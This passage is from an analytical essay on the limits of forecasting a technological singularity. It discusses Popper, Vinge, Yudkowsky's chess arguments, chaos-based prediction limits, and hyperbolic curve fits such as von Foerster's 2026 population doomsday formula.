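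The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument of this kind in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was arguing against historicism, the belief, held by some Marxists, that scientific laws of history allow people to predict its course. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument. Its premises are that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting it. In support of the second premise, he wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The post gives the example that if someone in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that understanding would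 have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument further and illustrated it with a conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because he has just invented it by describing it. *Alasdair MacIntyre – the Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs* (2021), a blog post about a lecture MacIntyre gave in 1972, summarises his thesis: people cannot predict social affairs in the way they can predict physical ones.

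Popper wrote that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may affect the outcome, and that it leaves room for predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The journalist Samuel Brittan, quoted by the publisher Routledge, went further and wrote that the argument "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". Popper accepted that his short argument for the second step was not a logical proof, but he later published what he considered a proof that no scientist or calculating machine can "predict, by scientific methods, its own future results". An AI would have to make its discoveries before it could predict them in full, but it could in principle estimate how long they would take without knowing what they were.

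Critics have questioned how much Popper's argument establishes. Herbert Marcuse, writing from the side Popper was attacking, reviewed the book in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959). He restated the argument's steps and called the supposed collapse of historicism "somehow premature". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a more specific objection. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody knows any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there is any such knowledge or that history depends on it. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains such questions.

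Mises Wire accepts that the future will almost certainly bring knowledge that nobody expects, but objects that this conclusion comes from experience, not logic. If logic alone made the date of a singularity unknowable, the details of AI research would be irrelevant. If the conclusion comes from experience, what matters is how many undiscovered ideas the date depends on, and people who know AI well can reasonably disagree about that. Someone who thinks larger versions of today's neural networks will be enough can estimate a date mainly from the supply of money, chips and electricity, while someone who thinks AI needs a new theory of intelligence has much less evidence to base an estimate on.

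A machine that can design better machines also differs from MacIntyre's wheel, which no one can describe properly without inventing it. Good described the ultraintelligent machine in 1965 without knowing how to build one. Similarly, Mises Wire points out that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. People can therefore forecast a milestone, a finite and checkable event, by describing what the machine will do. MacIntyre's problem would arise only if the forecast had to include the design.

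To forecast the date of an intelligence explosion, a forecaster needs to know only how long each generation of machines takes, whatever the machines are like inside. This is true even if, as some suggest, each generation will be just clever enough to design the next, so that nobody today could describe the tenth. Engineers successfully extrapolated the number of transistors on a chip for decades, even though nobody at the start could have described the factories that would make the later chips.

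Popper's argument is weaker than it seems for a literal singularity. Infinitely many improvements have to happen before t*, but on the hyperbolic curve nearly all of them happen at the very end. When A reaches a million, infinitely many doublings are still to come, and each may require ideas that nobody can imagine. But only a millionth of a unit of time is left, so the date is almost certain. As long as the growth law holds, the forecaster's ignorance of what the improvements will be has almost no effect on the timing.

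Popper's point about unknown ideas is a good reason to doubt that the law will hold. A new idea can change the pace of research as well as add to its results, and a missing idea can stall it, which was Solomonoff's worry about the falling cost of computing. No amount of past data can exclude such surprises. We therefore can't deduce the exact day from a scientific law, and any probability distribution over dates is less certain, with a good deal of probability on late dates and on "never". Some distributions are still better than others, just as an insurance company can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones or why.

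Li and colleagues treat new ideas in roughly this way, as improvements that arrive at random times, at a rate that rises with AI capability. Their model does not describe any of the improvements, but it gives a probability distribution for the blow-up date.

Ideas are much harder to count than the fires an insurer records. Li and colleagues give the example of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. An internal model produced all of them, and they were grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Neither the number of manuscripts nor the number of families measures how many new ideas the release contained. Li and colleagues' mathematics assumes an ideal observer who sees every useful idea and when it arrives, while real observers see manuscripts, experiments and new models. Even a forecaster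 who doesn't need to know what the ideas are has to estimate how fast they arrive, and the available records measure that rate poorly.

### Forecasts that change the date

A forecast of superhuman AI may well affect when it arrives, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. If people believe superhuman AI is close, investors may pay for more chips and researchers may change fields, which would bring the date forward. Governments may also restrict research, which would push the date back.

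Suppose AI will match the best human researchers in 10 years unless governments delay it. They will delay it until year 30 if the published forecast is under 15 years, and otherwise they will do nothing. Publishing a forecast of 10 years would therefore cause the delay and make the forecast wrong by 20 years. No published date can come true, because any forecast under 15 years leads to arrival in year 30, and any forecast of 15 years or more leads to arrival in year 10.

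Even someone who knew everything about AI and the governments could not publish a correct date, so the difficulty does not depend on whether knowledge is finite. It would be the same for an election or a run on a bank. It applies only to published forecasts. A forecaster who kept quiet could correctly expect the AI in 10 years.

The example depends on governments switching suddenly from doing nothing to causing a long delay. If they respond gradually, some published date will usually come true. Suppose the AI arrives after 30 years minus half the number of years in the forecast, so that nearer dates cause longer delays. A forecast of 10 years leads to arrival after 25, and a forecast of 30 years leads to arrival after 15, but a forecast of 20 years is correct. The same can happen when forecasts attract investment. If the AI arrives after 5 years plus half the number in the forecast, a forecast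 of 20 years leads to arrival after 15, but a forecast of 10 years is correct.

A forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the date. On a graph with the published date along the bottom and the resulting date up the side, a forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal line on which the two dates are equal. If the response to forecasts is gradual and all the dates lie within some fixed period, the curve must meet that line somewhere. A forecaster would still need to know the response accurately to find the right date. The curve need not meet the line if the response has a sudden jump, or if a warning can lead governments to stop the research for good.

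Publishing a probability doesn't always avoid the problem. If governments act only when the published chance of arrival within 15 years is above 50%, a forecast of 90% makes them act and prevents the arrival, while a forecast of 10% lets it happen. This is the only objection that can defeat a published distribution as well as a published day. A conditional forecast such as "10 years if governments do nothing, 30 if they intervene" survives it, because the forecast is true whatever governments do. Popper explicitly allowed this kind of prediction.

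MacIntyre counted people's undecided choices among the causes of unpredictability. Someone who has not yet decided between two courses of action can't predict which one they will take, although an outsider might. For the same reason, a government that has not decided whether to restrict AI can't simply look up the date of superhuman AI and plan around it, because the date depends partly on the decision. Engineers are used to dates that depend on their own decisions. The 2020 paper *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* notes that a blow-up may happen only from some starting values, and that people often control real systems to avoid those values. Engineers can use the calculated blow-up date for such a system to see how long they have to act.

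## Whether what comes after the date can be foreseen

A forecaster who got the date right might still have no idea what would happen next. The usual argument for this claim does not involve growth laws, and Vinge came to it through a problem with writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia about advanced AI, quotes him recalling that he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

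Vinge made the point more generally in 1993, when he wrote that "our models must be discarded" at the singularity. He thought science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". The wiki entry by steven0461 states the strong form of the event-horizon thesis, that superintelligence will make the world too strange for anyone to foresee, and that this unpredictability will differ in kind from any that earlier inventions caused.

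### Smarter, but not infinitely smart

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument for this thesis with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play them, and would be as good as the machine. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play nearly that well, so even they couldn't have predicted all its moves.

This argument does not require infinite intelligence. Deep Blue was a finite machine, and the reasoning works for any lead, however small. The first step of the finite-knowledge argument, that intelligence becomes infinite at t*, therefore adds no support to the content claim.

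But an argument that works for a small lead in ability can't establish a qualitative break. A club player can't predict every move of a slightly better one, yet no horizon separates them. To show that a superhuman mind's world would be alien to us, and not just that some of its actions would surprise us, Vinge needed a very wide gap, which he argued for separately. He wrote that a human-like mind running at high speed would be only weakly superhuman, and that something stronger would differ from us more profoundly, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking would not add up to any human insight. This is an analogy, and he admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for the weeks after the singularity.

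Yampolskiy (2019) turned the chess argument into a formal proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. Anyone who could would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

The proof refutes only perfect prediction. It leaves room for someone who is right 999 times in a thousand, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance. It also doesn't account for the time and tools a predictor has. With Deep Blue's code, plenty of paper and no deadline, a person could work out its next move by hand without being any good at chess. The obstacle is speed rather than understanding, since Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and a person checking one position a second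 would need more than six years to follow one second of its search. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, people already know how to play perfectly, so a superintelligence could not surprise them with a better move.

The proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". A programmer can be certain that a chess program will never make an illegal move without knowing which moves it will make. Whether anyone could give a similar guarantee for a superintelligence is a much harder question, but being unable to predict its exact actions doesn't rule one out.

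### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the longtime world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess the next move can only choose the best move they can find, so they would make the same guess for Kasparov as for Mr. G. But they can still believe that Kasparov is better, and they can test that belief by predicting that he will win.

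Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As the other mind gets smarter, an observer becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the outcome. The article illustrates the difference between predicting actions and predicting outcomes with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. A player facing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each possible move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good that the player missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

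One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball's path is very hard to calculate but the ball always ends up in the hole, and nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where a pinball will finish, whereas predicting that Kasparov will win also requires knowing that he is trying to. A third saw nothing mysterious in being able to predict an outcome but not the steps leading to it, and gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature.

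All these forecasts depend on knowing the goal. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets. If he were wrong about what the friend wanted, the friend's skill would make the forecast worse.

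For a superintelligence, then, the method predicts that the world will probably become whatever the superintelligence wants it to be, which is an incomplete forecast unless we know its goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew the goal because they wrote it into the program. Developers train today's language models instead, so they can't simply read off a model's goal. People can still make some general forecasts without knowing the goal. Arbital describes a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. Someone who saw superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried power efficiently, because a machine with almost any goal would need power.

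Chess also makes prediction easy by limiting what can happen. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock over the board. A superintelligence acting in the world would have many more options, including some that depend on facts people haven't discovered.

Machines in an intelligence explosion would face the same uncertainty. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an AI that builds a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. In Good's loop, this happens in every round. If a machine could foresee nothing about a smarter mind, it would be designing its successor blindly and could hardly expect the result to serve its purposes.

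### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought the word "unknowable" was stopping clever people from thinking. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Two weeks of open discussion followed in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

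Vinge immediately gave up the literal infinity, calling the suggestion that something goes infinite "probably the greatest weakness" of the word "singularity". He claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is a much milder claim than an opaque wall, and is close to Kurzweil's later remark that seeing past the horizon is difficult rather than impossible.

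Several commentators argued that physics limits what can happen after a singularity. The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that a useful prediction need not be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there was good reason to think it very likely. Nielsen thought people could at least exclude some futures. In 1982, for example, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. If quantum mechanics is right, superhuman engineers would face that limit too.

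Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could reach, but he told another commentator, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, that some supposedly immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part". Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument from Arbital that people in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen what people in the twentieth could do, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have the true laws of the universe. This is a good reason to be cautious about any single limit, but a weaker reason to expect all of them to fail, since much of today's physics has survived tests that no tenth-century theory faced.

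Commentators who drew on economics could say more about behaviour, but their assumptions were shakier. Bostrom, in comments that Yampolskiy also quotes, expected competing superintelligences to behave partly as economic rationality predicts. He thought a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that its values would come from the people who made it. A forecaster could then list the values those people were likely to hold, and the world would probably settle into the state that best satisfied one of them. This method works only if the makers succeed in passing on their values, and Bostrom recognised that they might fail. He added that if nothing at all were predictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because no present action would have foreseeable effects.

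Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they can't understand anything abstract, whereas humans can, and already have sciences of mind that describe many minds unlike their own. He thought a creature at this level could understand higher ones at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but said he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with an extraordinarily good intuition beneath it.

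Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, accepted the comparison with lower animals but drew a different conclusion. Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote, but their behaviour embodies a model of the world that works fairly well for dealing with humans. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived among humans for as long as humans have existed. Finney suggested that people might likewise predict the few things about posthumans that mattered to them while missing nearly everything else. However, his examples are all species that survived. Humans have wiped out other species by draining their marshes, a threat that those species' models of the world did not include.

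On 7 September Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. By then they disagreed much more about when the change would arrive than about whether anyone could foresee its content. Hanson said most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants may be very hard to imagine if they keep improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge expected superhuman AI within decades, and a comparable change within a few years after that.

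Dan Clemmensen had conceded much less in an exchange with Hanson that July. Hanson had argued that people's insight into the future gradually improves, with "no cliff beyond which we know *nothing*". Experts on banking or art, he said, already know things relevant to banking and art after the singularity. Clemmensen answered that a single superintelligence would probably have no use for banks, and that its art might mean as little to us as ours does to chimpanzees. He also objected that one of Hanson's papers assumed several superintelligences that wanted to expand, whereas a superintelligence might conclude that all such minds would rather merge.

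This objection applies to economic constraints but not to physical ones. Economics describes what happens when many agents want scarce things, so it would have little to describe in a world with only one agent. The speed of light would be the same however many agents there were. But physics mostly supports forecasts about what cannot happen, and Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about social or political institutions.

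### Limits on a superintelligence's own foresight

A superintelligence might also be unable to predict very far ahead. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), an AI conference paper, defines intelligence by its presumed purpose of foreseeing the future and planning for it. Its next question is how much further ahead a mind could see if it knew vastly more.

Its main example is a rule that produces each number by squaring the last and subtracting 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then 0.8225, then about −1.22, and it never settles into a repeating pattern. Suppose these numbers are an object's position in metres, second by second. A small error in the starting position grows, on average, by a factor of about 1.7 every second. With a starting error of one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom, the forecast stays good for 49 seconds. Measuring a million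 times more accurately extends that to only 74 seconds.

This is how chaotic systems behave in general. If errors grow at the rate λ, an error that starts at size δ reaches size Δ after a time

t = log(Δ/δ)/λ

Because δ is inside a logarithm, each millionfold improvement in accuracy adds the same amount of time to the forecast, here 25 seconds. Improving from atomic accuracy to the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, which the paper treats as the smallest distance anyone could measure, makes the forecast reach only about three times as far. For one case of three bodies moving under their own gravity, the same improvement extends the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

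Predictions about real systems have similar limits. The paper cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the measurements become. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disc. After 12 bounces, an error that began the size of an atom is as large as the discs.

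If these calculations are right, they are also forecasts about the world after a singularity. They imply that no superintelligence will be able to predict a year ahead whether it will rain on a particular street on a particular afternoon, unless it controls the weather.

That exception weakens the paper's conclusion that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at planning. A planner who can keep measuring and correcting doesn't need to predict far ahead. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C without a weather forecast, and a good pinball player keeps the ball in play without calculating 12 bounces.

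The paper's evidence from chess is also weaker than its mathematics. The chess program Stockfish searched 100 positions to various depths, and the "best" moves were defined as those it chose after looking at 17 billion continuations. By that standard, it was no more likely to choose one of the best moves after looking at about a billion continuations than after about eight million. The experiment therefore shows how quickly Stockfish's choices settle, not how close they are to perfect play. As the paper mentions, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions with a neural network, beat Stockfish decisively in a match of 1,000 games. Small advantages also add up. The paper estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games.

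### Unpredictability that people already live with

Szabo, who asked why anyone would call a whole period a singularity, also objected to the event-horizon reading. If a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, he argued, then the stock market is constantly in one, and so is most of the weather. He added that futurists have always predicted badly, so an unpredictable future is nothing new. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity has already happened. He says it was the industrial revolution, which was over by the end of 1918 and made long-term extrapolation impossible even for geniuses.

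A reader of Szabo's post answered that people can say a good deal about markets and the weather. Share prices tend to rise over the decades, and the warming that climate scientists debate is limited to a few degrees. But nobody can say with similar confidence whether there will be any people after a singularity. The reply is fair, but it makes the singularity an extreme case of ordinary uncertainty, whereas under the event-horizon thesis the uncertainty is of a different kind.

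Szabo's two examples, the weather and the stock market, are unpredictable for different reasons. The weather is chaotic, and no one is trying to outwit the forecaster. In a stock market, if traders can see that a share will be worth more next week, they buy it now, and the price rises today. As with Deep Blue, anyone who could reliably predict the remaining price changes would have to be better at the game than the market. Ordinary investors have long dealt with a market that prices shares better than they can. They can safely predict that it won't offer easy profits, even though they can't predict how prices will move next.

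### When and what

The chess argument applies to minds that are already smarter than the forecaster. It doesn't stop anyone from predicting when the first AI able to outperform the best human researchers will arrive, because people, and machines no better than people, will do the work that leads to it. Popper's argument about undiscovered ideas is a separate obstacle. Later dates are harder to predict because how soon an intelligence explosion reaches a given level depends on what superhuman researchers do. Knowing their goal may not be enough, just as a weak player who is sure that Kasparov will win still can't say on which move.

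Vinge gave a range of years for the singularity without claiming to know what would come next, though he expected the event that set it off to surprise "perhaps even" the researchers involved. Someone who knew the goals of superhuman machines could also have a good idea of what they would do but no idea when anyone would build them.

Both situations are common in everyday life. A lottery announces the time of its draw weeks in advance, but nobody knows which numbers will come up. A driver with a dying car battery knows what will happen when it fails, but not which day it will fail.

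## Dates found by fitting curves to history

Some researchers estimate the date of a singularity by fitting a hyperbola to a long historical record and finding the year in which the curve goes to infinity. The most famous date of this kind, Friday 13 November 2026, came from a study of world population that was unrelated to machines.

### The doomsday formula

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated what would happen if the human population kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

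Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows the growth of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so as their numbers rise, each fly leaves fewer surviving offspring and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people were different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until, in game-theory terms, all of humanity acts as one player against nature. Each additional person then makes the coalition a little better at keeping everyone else alive.

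They built this into a growth law by assuming that the growth rate, births minus deaths per head, rises with a power of the population itself. This is the law dA/dt = kA^(1+ε) with people in place of AI capability. Solving it gives N, the number of people in year t:

N = K/(t* − t)^(1/ε)

where K is a constant. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and chose K, t* and ε to make the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

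N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of 1.01, so the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

A margin that wide can't pick out a day. The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was November 13, a Friday in 2026. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) calls the choice of day a joke. The 1960 paper makes another joke by running the formula backwards to place "Adam", a population of one, about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

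Von Foerster and colleagues believed they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they wanted society to prevent it with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to reduce the average family to just over two children. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve, since technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations.

They also claimed that rulers could have calculated the date from the formula and the population figures of their time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. (*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* misreports this as Charlemagne expecting a singularity 300 years ahead.) Yakovenko's analysis makes the claim doubtful. He finds that population growth became about four times as fast around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.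 The curve he fits to the years before 1700 goes to infinity in 3130, so extending it in Elizabeth's reign would have given a date eleven centuries too late.

On 13 November 2026 there were a little over eight billion people. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives the years in which the population passed each billion up to six, and the 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko.

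| Year | World population (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.89 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.81 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.56 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.72 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.76 |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 54 |

For most of this period the formula was too low. Its totals were still fairly close, with errors of 6% in 1987 and 13% in 1999, but its growth rate had diverged from the actual rate decades earlier. In the formula the rate rises without limit, reaching 3.6% a year in 1999 and 29% in 2023. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

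### Why the population left the curve

No human population could have followed the formula to the end. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's people. If they all had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year, and the growth rate given by the formula passed that level at the end of 2022. As with machines, a minimum generation time prevents the population from growing to infinity in a finite time.

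The population stopped following the curve long before it came near that limit, because people chose to have fewer children. Families shrank towards the size that von Foerster wanted without anyone building a peoplo-stat. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and futurist Modis (2012) attributes the change mainly to rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than raise large families. According to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and fell to 132 million in 2025, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

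This broke a link the hyperbola depended on. For most of history, a good idea about farming produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Once greater wealth no longer led people to have more children, new ideas still made people richer but no longer more numerous, so the number of people who could think up further ideas stopped accelerating. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, ideas get harder to find in the most plausible models, so the population must grow exponentially just to keep the economy growing exponentially. On that view, it is no surprise that growth hasn't sped up since 1880.

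AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers if companies could add AI researchers by buying more chips. Hyperbolic growth would then be possible until something else limited it. But no one can predict from the population record when that would begin, because it depends on when AI becomes able to do the research.

Yakovenko still takes a date from the population data. He plots 1/N, where N is the population, and compares the points with the straight line that hyperbolic growth would produce, which reaches zero in 2030. The points lie close to this line between 1700 and 2000 but bend away from it after 2000. He therefore replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall as steep as the rise, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

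Yakovenko's forecast already looks wrong. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and had been growing by about 75 million a year, a pace that would have taken it past 8.23 billion by the end of 2025. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) fits an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the population since 1950. Both this curve and Yakovenko's fit the recent past well, but this one reaches 9.0 billion people in 2040, while Yakovenko's has fallen to 7.9 billion by then.

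### Why the date is hard to pin down

Under the law that von Foerster used, the time left before the blow-up is 1/(ε × growth rate), so halving ε doubles that time. Historical records determine the growth rate fairly well but ε much less well, because ε depends on how quickly the growth rate has been rising. Any error in ε causes an error in the predicted date.

Very different dates can fit the same data. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the 1960 curve by hand, notes that a doomsday in 2100 fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99. Johansen and Sornette, who fitted data from year 0 to 1998 in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, called such fits "highly degenerate" because many different curves fit the data almost equally well. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best exponents were, by Yakovenko's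 account, 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, which all give curves close to a simple hyperbola. When they let the date vary freely, the best fit put it in 2078, with an exponent of 1.9.

Johansen and Sornette settled on 2052, give or take ten years. They added oscillations to the curve that speed up as the date approaches, and found the same date in population, world output and stock prices. The oscillations may be real, but an extra term always improves the fit, as they acknowledged. They expected a change of regime around 2052, not an infinite population, and thought the change might already have begun.

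An exponential can also be mistaken for a hyperbola. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 1.25 after ten years. One forecaster fits the hyperbola 50/(50 − t), and another fits an exponential that grows by 25% every ten years.

| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 2.44 |
| 49 | 50 | 2.98 |
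| 50 | infinite | 3.05 |

The curves differ by at most 0.7% during the first ten years. After 20 years they differ by less than 7%, which was the typical error in the 1960 fit. Nobody could tell from data that noisy which forecaster was right, even though one expects the quantity to become infinite in year 50 and the other expects it to have tripled by then.

A longer record helps only if the same law held throughout. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds a doomsday-type rise in population between 1680 and 1966, and two much older ones, in the early Neolithic and between about 1500 and 700 BCE. Population estimates for the older periods are very rough. If those rises were real, both gave way to steady exponential growth, and a forecaster living through either one would have calculated a date for a singularity that did not happen.

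The margins of error that researchers publish don't allow for any of this. All four of these fits use world population:

| Fit | Data | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | time of Christ to 1950s | 2027 ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette | 0 to 1998 | 2052 ± 10 years |
| Yakovenko | 1700 to 2023 | 2030 |
| *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | 1000 to 2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 years |

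No two of the three stated ranges overlap. Each range assumes that its chosen curve is right and covers only the scatter of the data around it. The narrowest range comes from a curve that fits the present badly. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* forces its hyperbola through the population of 2020, and the resulting curve implies an increase of about 120 million people a year, when the actual increase was about 75 million.

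The same study warns against reading the date as the time by which growth must slow down. Its equations contain nothing that limits growth, such as scarce resources, so they can't show when a limit will start to matter. Population growth began to slow almost 60 years before the date in the 1960 formula, and nothing in the formula indicated that it would.

### World output

Roodman, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, preferred to study economic output, which he considered a better measure of the world's capacity to innovate. Its growth has also slowed less than population growth. In his series, which runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019, annual output rises from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion in 1990 prices. The earliest figure is four million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of the income needed for subsistence.

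Roodman added chance to the growth law, so that a plague can set the economy back and an early invention can bring forward everything that depends on it. In one of his first 20 simulated histories the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is 1 in 10^69.

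Roodman's range is too narrow. He says that it leaves out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure, and his own test suggests that the structure is wrong. For a series of dates, he fitted the model to earlier data only and compared its simulated paths with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the paths, while all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, high and low results would have appeared in no particular order. The model does not account for the burst of growth in the nineteenth century or for the slower, steadier growth of recent decades.

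The date also requires faster growth than is happening. Roodman's curve, without randomness, reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. For a curve of that shape, growth in 2019 should already have been about 6% a year, roughly twice the actual rate.

Six years later, Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gets a date of 2047. He contrasts this with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and more countries catch up with the richest. He concludes from the conflict that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, though he doesn't expect infinite output. In the 2020 version of the paper, adding natural resources to the model removes the infinities, and an explosion can turn into a collapse.

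### Lists of milestones

A more ambitious approach is to fit the pace of evolution and history as a whole. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the list of 27 milestones behind one of Kurzweil's charts, which Modis had compiled. It begins with the origin of the Milky Way and ends with the internet. Dividing 1 by the number of years between successive milestones gives their rate, and Korotayev found that it closely follows

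rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

This means about one milestone per thousand years at the time of Christ and about one per century around 1829. The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation. Korotayev then tried a list of 20 turning points that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without using any of Modis's sources. The fit was equally close, and the date was 2027.

Korotayev was astonished by the agreement and took it as evidence of a real regularity in evolution, but he doesn't expect an explosion. World population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then departed from it, and he thinks the pace of technological and social change has begun to slow in the same way.

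A 99.9% fit is much weaker evidence for a date than it sounds. The date depends almost entirely on the last five of Modis's 27 milestones, since the other 22 happened more than a thousand years ago. Other calculations from similar lists have given very different dates. Panov's own method put the singularity in 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko's put it in 1981.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* refitted the two lists Korotayev had used and got 2058 ± 17.8 years for Modis's and 2016 ± 2.9 years for Panov's. Korotayev's date for Modis's list was 2029, and most of the difference comes from an error in the later study. Modis counted his years back from 2000, but the study counts the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the invention of the transistor around 1970 and the arrival of the internet around 2015. Correcting this changes 2058 to 2038. The remaining nine years come from the fitting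 method.

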